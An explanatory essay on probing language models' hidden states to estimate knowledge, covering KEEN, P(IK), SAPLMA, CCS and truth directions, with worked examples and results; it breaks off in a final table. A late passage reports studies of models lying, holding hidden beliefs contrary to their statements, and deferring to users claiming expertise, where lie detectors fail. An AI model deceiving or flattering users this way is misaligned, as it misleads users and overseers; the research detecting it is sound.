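# Daniela Gottesman's KEEN and other probes of what language models know

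## Hidden states, probes and three meanings of "the model knows"

KEEN, short for Knowledge Estimation of ENtities, is a method for estimating how much a language model knows about a person, place or thing from how the model processes its name. Daniela Gottesman and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University introduced it in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024). Given a name such as "Napoleon", KEEN computes a score between 0 and 1 from numbers inside the model, before the model generates any text. The score estimates how accurately the model will answer questions or write about Napoleon.

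Earlier methods had similar aims. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a given question. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal state, and Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched that state for a truth-like signal without labels. People describe all of this work as measuring what a model knows, but that phrase covers several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Comparing the methods is meant to show which claim each one supports, and what an estimate for a whole entity adds to an estimate for a single question or statement.

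### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, for example, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". A model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2), each of which revises every list. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. In most of the models that Gottesman and Geva studied, it is four to five thousand numbers long.

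Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. For the token at position *i* and layer *ℓ*,

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

where *h* is the hidden state, *a* the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities determine what it writes next.

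In models of this type, attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so "oleon" is the first position at which the whole name is available. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with "Michael Jordan". An attention head must bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" before an MLP there can respond to the combination and supply "basketball". The restriction also matters for KEEN, because a question that comes after the name cannot change the hidden state at the name, so whatever that state contains about Napoleon does not depend on the question.

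### How a probe works and what its success shows

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states. To test whether a model's hidden states carry information about nationality, a researcher could collect a few thousand people's names, run each through the model, save the hidden state at the name's last token and label it with the person's country. She would then fit the probe on some of the names and test it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction.

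If the probe does well on names it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information from which it can predict nationality. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a model had to pick out one value among about 50. On trials where it gave the wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with roughly 2% for guessing.

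A good score can also mislead about what the hidden state contains. The probe may detect something correlated with the property, such as fame instead of knowledge, and a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. Researchers can check for memorising by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones, a method Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang. If a probe scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, its high score is very little evidence that the hidden state contains the property. Linear probes tend to do better on this test than complex ones. A poor score is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract.

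A researcher has to intervene on a model to show that it uses some piece of information. One technique is to remove from the hidden state the direction that the probe relies on and check whether the model's output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept probes for detection and for a first sorting of cases, but not as evidence about mechanism without a test of this kind. KEEN belongs with these more modest uses because it is meant to predict how accurate the model will be, which requires only a dependable correlate. That correlate may stop being dependable on entities unlike those in the training set.

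### Three things "the model knows" can mean

Take the sentence "the model knows about Napoleon." It could be a claim about a question, a statement or a person.

In one sense, a model knows a fact if it can answer a question about it. For example, when asked where Napoleon was born, it replies "Corsica". *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) gives this as the most common definition of knowledge in language models. Anyone can check whether a model meets it, but the result can depend on the wording of the question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may name Berlin as the capital of Germany in one sentence and Hamburg in a paraphrase. They also wonder whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

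"The model knows" can also mean that the model represents a statement, such as "Napoleon was born in Corsica", as true. This means that something in its hidden states differs systematically between true and false statements. The model does not have to produce the statement itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the existence of such representations as an open hypothesis and sets out conditions for calling them beliefs. That caution seems right, because a probe could be detecting many things besides truth.

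Saying that the model knows about a person, such as Napoleon, means that it has a lot of accurate information about him, which is a matter of degree. A natural measure is per-subject accuracy, the share of a set of questions about him that the model answers correctly. This measure describes the whole set rather than any single question, and it depends on who chose the questions.

A simple example distinguishes the three meanings. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about Napoleon. It gets eleven of the twelve about his battles right, but none of the eight about his family and schooling, including one about which military academy he attended. Its per-subject accuracy is 55%, so it holds a fair amount of accurate information about him, yet it cannot name the academy. A different model could also score 55% while naming the academy and confusing Austerlitz with Jena. Gottesman and Geva give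 nearly the same example when they discuss the limits of their method. KEEN can estimate a model's accuracy on Napoleon at 55% without revealing that the academy is one of the gaps.

The model in the example never produces the true statement "Napoleon attended the École Militaire in Paris", but its hidden states might still mark it as true. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found cases like this. They put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a linear probe to judge from the hidden states whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Across the three models, ranking by the probe revealed on average 40% more knowledge than the best ranking based on the model's output probabilities,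 with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, so by their definition the models know answers they do not produce. Someone who defines knowledge as answering the question would say the models don't know these answers.

The methods differ along these lines. The P(IK) score of Kadavath and colleagues concerns whether the model will answer a question. Their P(True) score, the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell and the search of Burns and colleagues all evaluate a particular answer or statement. KEEN estimates how much accurate information the model holds about an entity.

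### Why look at the name

A model's hidden states at Napoleon's name are a good place to look for facts about him if the model gathers those facts as it reads the name, before it has a question to answer. The main reason to think it does comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J correctly complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", using about 1,200 sentences for each model. Here is their account applied to "Napoleon came from the island of".

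1. In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the hidden state at "oleon" with many attributes of Napoleon. Corsica may be among them, along with France, emperor and Waterloo.
2. Information from the rest of the sentence, "came from the island of", reaches the final position, where the model will predict the next word.
3. In the upper layers, attention from the final position to the name picks out the attribute that fits and brings it over. The model writes "Corsica".

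To measure the enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the name's last token into its 50 top-ranked vocabulary tokens, and measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. When they switched off the early MLPs at the name's last token in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

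They tested the later steps by blocking attention from the final position to selected tokens over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. In 68% of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one attention update to the final position had the eventual answer as its top token. That answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the hidden state at the name, so attention was selecting it rather than just passing along the top-ranked token.

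If the model loads its facts about Napoleon at his name, before any question arrives, then the hidden state there (the subject representation) should look different for an entity the model knows well and one it hardly knows. Earlier work had also extracted many individual attributes from subject representations with simple linear functions, as Gottesman and Geva point out, so a small probe like KEEN might be enough to detect the difference.

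Newer work supports probing at the name but complicates the account of how models recall facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that two more recent models usually finished the necessary processing at the name early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, and for about 80% of them, an alternative set of layers also worked. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates facts more in attention than in MLPs in Qwen-based models. For facts that change with the date, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes a route through the name's last token alongside a direct route at the final position, which a probe at the name would miss.

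The 2023 evidence also does not cover what happens when a model is wrong, because Geva and colleagues used only sentences that the models completed correctly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* and found two kinds. Some have little to do with the subject, as when a model that has no information about an obscure person guesses a city. Others come from a strong association with the subject, as when a model places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. In the second case, the model follows much the same internal steps as it does for a correct answer. A rich hidden state at the name is thus a sign that the model has plenty to recall, but what it recalls may still be wrong.

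### Correlation, AUROC and calibration

Pearson's correlation, *r*, is one of three measures that recur in the experiments. It shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. It suits KEEN because both the score and the per-subject accuracy are numbers on a scale. Halving every score leaves *r* unchanged, so scores can correlate highly with accuracy and still be too high or too low.

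AUROC suits yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Cheang and colleagues' experiments on a LLaMA model, existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on errors with little connection to the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like the one about Obama.

A method is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. If it gives each of 100 questions a 0.8 chance of a correct answer, the model should get about 80 of them right.

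A method can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model answers four questions about Napoleon, and a method gives them these scores beforehand:

| Question | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who won at Austerlitz? | 0.95 | right |
| In what year was Waterloo? | 0.90 | right |
| Which military academy did he attend? | 0.85 | wrong |
| What was his mother's name? | 0.80 | wrong |

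Both right answers score above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But the average score is 0.875, and the model got only half the questions right. A user who looked up every answer with a score below 0.5 would look up nothing and accept both errors. With a cut-off of 0.87, the user would catch both, but would need some questions with known answers to choose that cut-off.

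## Judging an answer or a statement: three earlier methods

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to score questions before answering them, much as in the Napoleon table. This score, called P(IK) for "I know", is the model's predicted probability that it will answer the question correctly. They also studied P(True), the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. For the question about Napoleon's military academy, P(IK) depends only on the question, while P(True) could be low for "Saint-Cyr" and high for "the École Militaire". A model could have a low P(IK) and still give the right academy a high P(True), just as a person may recognise a name she cannot recall.

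P(True) needs no training. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed it the question and the answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score was the probability the model gave to "(A)". The scores clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but they became reasonably well calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least on tasks with short answers.

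P(IK) takes more work, because the model has to learn which questions it tends to get right:

1. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and marked each answer right or wrong.
2. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". This pushes the prediction towards two thirds.
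3. They added an output head, a small component that turns a hidden state into one probability, and read it at the last token of the question.
4. They trained the head and the whole model together.

Training in the last step changes the model, so P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense. A good score shows what the model can learn to predict about itself, not necessarily what its hidden states contained before training.

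P(IK) also measures success, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to the researchers that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random. And the score depends on what is in the prompt. P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

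On trivia questions held back from training, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606 and it gave nearly every passage a low score. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well (0.928) but was poorly calibrated. Training on LAMBADA, arithmetic and code as well as trivia raised the LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853, so the model could learn to predict its success on that task but had not learned to from trivia alone.

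A model could get a high AUROC on trivia just by judging how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. They trained each model to predict its own success, then looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Group of questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
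|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the group of questions it could answer itself than to the other group. If P(IK) measured only difficulty shared by both models, both should have given the higher average to the same group. But the gaps are only 0.055 and 0.068, and the questions were selected because the models differ on them.

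In a further experiment, the researchers trained copies of both models to predict A's record, and the copy of B did as well as the copy of A (both about 0.863). When predicting B's record, the copy of B did slightly better, 0.872 to 0.846. So P(IK) contains something specific to the model, but most of its predictive power seems to come from features of the question that another model of similar ability can learn just as well.

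### SAPLMA: a classifier for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tried to detect whether a statement is true from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows. For example, a text is likely to correct the mistake after "The sun orbits the Earth".

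Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they filled in a template from a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by taking the value from another row, such as 34. They ran each statement through a model, saved the hidden state at the last token, and trained a small neural network on these states to label the statement true or false. They named the network SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). To keep it from just learning facts about a topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

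SAPLMA labelled 71% of statements correctly on average for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, two models from Meta. These figures are for the best of five layers, so they are slightly inflated. With Llama, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy. In a check for memorising, the classifier fitted 86% of its training statements with the real labels but only 62.5% with shuffled ones, which is a reasonably good result.

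SAPLMA was worse at catching errors the model made itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 statements, which three people fact-checked. At the best layer, the classifier classified 64% of them correctly. It labelled about 70% as true, but only 49% were. Its AUROC was 0.76, so part of the problem was the cut-off. When they used 30% of the statements to choose a better cut-off, about 0.88 instead of 0.5, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

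Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, suspected that SAPLMA had learned something that merely accompanies truth in these datasets. They rebuilt it for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added "not" to some of the test statements. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The classifier thus mislabeled most of the negated facts, as one would expect if it responded to the association between "earth" and "orbit the sun" but not to "doesn't". Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

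Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that better data can fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those that are true are nearly the same ones that are widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe that detected wide belief would score just as well, so the test cannot distinguish it from a probe that detects truth on questions that people get wrong or cannot settle, where the difference matters most. This seems to me the more serious objection, since it is easy to add negated sentences to a training set but hard to add contested ones.

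The negation failure depended on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as working, which is a low threshold because 0.5 is chance.

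A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 of 32 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always scored false negated sentences above true ones. In the middle layers they handled both kinds of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers, so their result is more likely due to their older, weaker model than to a badly chosen layer.

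Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced the original SAPLMA results and then made the test more realistic. Many of the original falsehoods were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The researchers replaced them with falsehoods that were about as plausible as the truth according to the model, and dropped facts that the model didn't seem to have learned. A classifier trained on the original data still worked on the new statements, but less accurately. Its best average accuracy for Llama 2-7b was 74%, compared with 83% on the original statements.

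SAPLMA barely worked on text the models wrote. Servedio and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. They trained and tested SAPLMA on those answers, and its average accuracy was only 55% to 59%, depending on the model and layer. These questions are borderline by design, so the figure probably understates SAPLMA's accuracy on a model's answers in general, but they are also the questions where a user would most want help.

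### CCS: searching for truth without labels

SAPLMA needs people to label statements first. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a method meant to work without labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a question.

Take the question "Was Napoleon born in Corsica?" The researcher writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". This is a contrast pair. She runs both versions through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token of each. She does the same for many other questions, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, to remove the effect of the word itself. A linear probe turns the two results into probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version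 is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Here are some possible outputs for the Napoleon pair:

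| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss. Without the consistency loss, it could label both versions false. To get an answer, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The average is 0.85 in the top row, which means "yes", and 0.15 in the bottom row, which means "no", but the loss is the same in both. Training therefore doesn't determine which side is true. Burns and colleagues handled this by reporting whichever of the two labellings was more accurate, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

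They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and yes/no questions about a passage. They averaged the results over five models, leaving out a sixth because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Calibrated zero-shot, which asks the model directly and shifts the cut-off so that the two answers come out equally often, scored 67.2%. A supervised probe with access to the labels reached 83.7%. CCS recovered a good deal of information without labels, but the hidden states contained considerably more.

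In the most striking experiment, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while its hidden states still encoded the correct answer. The misleading prompts didn't affect most models, but they lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

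The experiment shows that hidden states can remain informative when a model's answers get worse. It does not establish that CCS detected what the model knew while it was giving wrong answers, because a footnote in the paper reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The misleading prefix may therefore have hurt because it was unfamiliar, and not because the model was copying falsehoods. CCS also held up only on hidden states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input. On those from the decoder, which writes the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

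Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, challenged the idea behind CCS by proving that a probe for any yes/no feature of a question can reduce both losses to zero. Suppose a probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has more than ten words, and the reverse when it does not. The consistency and confidence losses are then both 0 for every pair, although the probe measures only length. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same point, that one would expect this kind of consistency from every binary variable.

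The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on the hidden states of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Many of the probes had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

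Other unsupervised methods made the same mistakes, which suggests that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent once the pairs are set up. The original results fit this reading. Burns and colleagues also tried a method without the consistency loss, which took the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. It scored 70.1%, barely below CCS.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without planting any distraction. On pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", CCS reached a very low loss but was only 50% to 57% accurate. At LLaMA 30b's last layer, the probe's scores averaged 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, so it was detecting the negation that subtracting the averages was supposed to hide.

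Newer methods are also more accurate than CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), another method that needs no labels scored 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while CCS scored 63% at its best layer.

### Truth directions in newer models

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. Work from 2022 and 2023 did not settle whether a model has one such direction or many, and results from larger, more recent models partly support both views.

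Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth, from definitions and empirical facts to fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction exists, though a probe trained on one kind of case may miss it. The model may make little use of this direction, since pushing hidden states along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

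Truth directions are also less dependable when a statement requires calculation. Poulis and colleagues found that they appear in earlier layers for simple facts than for arithmetic or for counting how many of five cities are in a given country.

Some probes fail when the wording of the question changes. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to hidden states after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and got an AUROC of 0.815. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650. They then compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and found a few directions that changed with the instruction. Removing these directions from the probe raised its AUROC to 0.802, which shows that the hidden states still contained information about correctness,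 mixed with information about how to reply.

Detecting lies is even harder. Azaria and Mitchell's title mentions lying, but their models only read false statements or made mistakes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

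In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and found that more capable models were easier to catch. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experiment favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

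## Judging an entity: how KEEN works and what it found

The methods described so far need a question, an answer or a statement to judge, while KEEN needs only a name.

### From a name to a score

Here is how KEEN scores George Washington on Pythia 12B, an open model with 36 layers:

1. The model reads "This document describes George Washington". The opening words keep the name out of the first position in the text, where hidden states tend to be unusual and could distort the score.
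2. KEEN takes the hidden state at the last token of the name from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way up, which in Pythia 12B are layers 26, 27 and 28. Each hidden state is a list of 5,120 numbers.
3. It rescales each number to between 0 and 1, a step called min-max scaling. If a number ranges from −2 to 6 across entities and is 4 for Washington, it becomes 0.75.
4. It averages the three lists into a single list, *z*.
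5. Like other linear probes, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. It then passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z))

Here θ is the list of learned weights. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 0.7 gives about 0.67. When Gottesman and Geva left out the sigmoid, nearly all the scores were close to 0.5.

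Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to reduce the squared difference between each entity's score and the model's measured accuracy on that entity. If KEEN gave Washington 0.57 and the measured value was 0.67, the squared error would be 0.01. For Pythia 12B, the probe has more weights (5,120) than there are training entities (2,223), so it could easily memorise its training data. It should therefore be judged by its results on new entities.

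### What the score tries to predict

Gottesman and Geva trained separate probes for two targets. One is the model's accuracy on questions about a subject. Pythia 12B answered 12 questions about Washington, including ones about his religion and his father, and got 67% right. The other target is FActScore, the share of claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. Pythia 12B's text about Washington contained 35 claims, and Wikipedia supported 74% of them, including that he was the first president but not that he studied at the College of William and Mary.

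For the question target, the researchers took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a dataset that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built for *When Not to Trust Language Models* to cover obscure entities as well as famous ones. They wrote about 5.3 questions per entity by filling templates such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" with facts from the database Wikidata. They counted a question as answered correctly if, for at least one wording, the model's answer contained any accepted form of the correct answer. They used 65% of the entities for training, 15% for choosing settings and the remaining 694 for testing.

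The biographies came from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who introduced the measure in *FActScore*. They had a dozen models write biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker split each biography into short claims and compared them with Wikipedia. The checker comes close to human raters on average but misjudges some individual claims. FActScore also ignores what a biography leaves out, so a model can score well by stating only a few safe facts. The collection includes Pythia 12B only in two versions further trained to follow instructions, so the biographies listed under Pythia 12B presumably come from one of those.

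### Correlations with accuracy

Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with three simpler predictors. One was popularity, measured by views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The other two were probes of the same form as KEEN, one reading only the last layer's attention output at the end of the name and the other only its MLP output there. The table gives the correlation with the target on test entities for these predictors and for the version of KEEN described above.

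| Target and model | Page views | Last MLP | Last attention | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Questions, Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Questions, Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Questions, LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Questions, LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Questions, Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
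| Biographies, Pythia 12B | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Biographies, Vicuna 13B | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On questions, KEEN had the highest correlation for all six models, though its lead over the attention probe was only 0.04 to 0.08. KEEN may have done better because it reads the full hidden state, which adds up the contributions of all the layers so far, while the attention probe reads a single contribution. On biographies, the attention probe did practically as well as KEEN.

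The choice of layers made little difference, as long as they were not the earliest. On Pythia 12B and LLaMA2 7B, probes trained on the last three layers had correlations of 0.64 and 0.63, about the same as KEEN's. Probes trained on the first three layers still reached 0.50 and 0.45, so a good part of the signal is available early in the model's processing of the name.

Raw page views are a weak baseline. They range from about a thousand to around a hundred million, so a few very famous entities dominate a measure of straight-line fit. The logarithm of page views is a fairer baseline because it treats every tenfold increase as equal. Mallen and colleagues grouped questions by log popularity and found correlations with accuracy from roughly 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that they also tried log popularity with a threshold. KEEN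 still did better in every case, but for Vicuna's biographies the margin was only 0.66 to 0.65, so public page-view counts were about as useful there as the model's hidden states.

Better measures of popularity might narrow the gap on questions too. For example, *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025) counts how many Wikipedia language editions cover an entity and how many Wikipedia documents mention the subject and the answer together.

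### How far off a single score can be

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for. On questions, KEEN's correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 mean that its scores account for 34% to 46% of the variation in accuracy between entities.

The researchers also report mean squared errors. Taking the square root gives KEEN a typical error of 0.20 to 0.25 when predicting accuracy on questions, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for predictions based on page views. If KEEN gives Napoleon a score of 0.55, the model's accuracy on questions about him could easily be 0.35 or 0.75. KEEN's scores can therefore separate groups of well-known and little-known entities, but they are only a rough guide to any one entity.

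Some of this error comes from the target, because accuracy measured on only about five questions per entity depends a lot on which questions are in the set. If a model could answer half of all possible questions about an entity, its accuracy on five random ones would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.2, so even a perfect estimate of its broader knowledge would look inaccurate on this test.

KEEN's scores are also less spread out than the true values. On the trend lines that Gottesman and Geva fitted, the average score was about 0.28 for entities on which Pythia 12B got every question wrong and about 0.72 for those on which it got every question right. For Vicuna 13B, the figures were 0.32 and 0.68. An entity on which Pythia's accuracy was 0.67, as it was for Washington, would get a score of about 0.57.

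This narrow spread is normal for a predictor that minimises squared error with incomplete information, because extreme guesses produce large errors when they are wrong. For such a predictor, the slope of the trend line should be close to the squared correlation. The slope is 0.36 for Vicuna, which matches the squared correlation, and 0.44 for Pythia, where the squared correlation is 0.41. The narrow spread therefore comes mostly from the moderate correlation. It still matters when choosing a cut-off, since a search for scores below 0.2 would probably miss most of the entities about which the model got everything wrong.

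KEEN's scores for Pythia 12B were also somewhat too high overall. The model's average accuracy on the validation entities was about 0.35, while the trend line gives 0.43. So the attention probe had a slightly smaller squared error than KEEN (0.051 against 0.056), despite its lower correlation.

### Transfer to biographies and the size of the samples

If KEEN detects general knowledge about an entity, a probe trained on questions should also predict the accuracy of biographies the model writes. Gottesman and Geva tested this on Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 between the probes' predictions and FActScore. Only one person in the biography data was also in the question training set, so the probes could not have succeeded by memorizing individual people.

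The question probe's ranking of entities carried over to biographies better than its predicted scores did. For Pythia, its typical error was 0.27, compared with 0.12 for a probe trained on biographies. A user would need some scored biographies to correct the overall level of its predictions.

The biography results seem to rest on fewer people than the paper states. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities were unrelated. It depends on the correlation *r* and the number of entities *n* through the statistic

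t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

so the reported *r* and p-value together imply a value for *n*. Rounding makes the results approximate.

| Result | *r* | Reported p-value | Implied *n* | Stated *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
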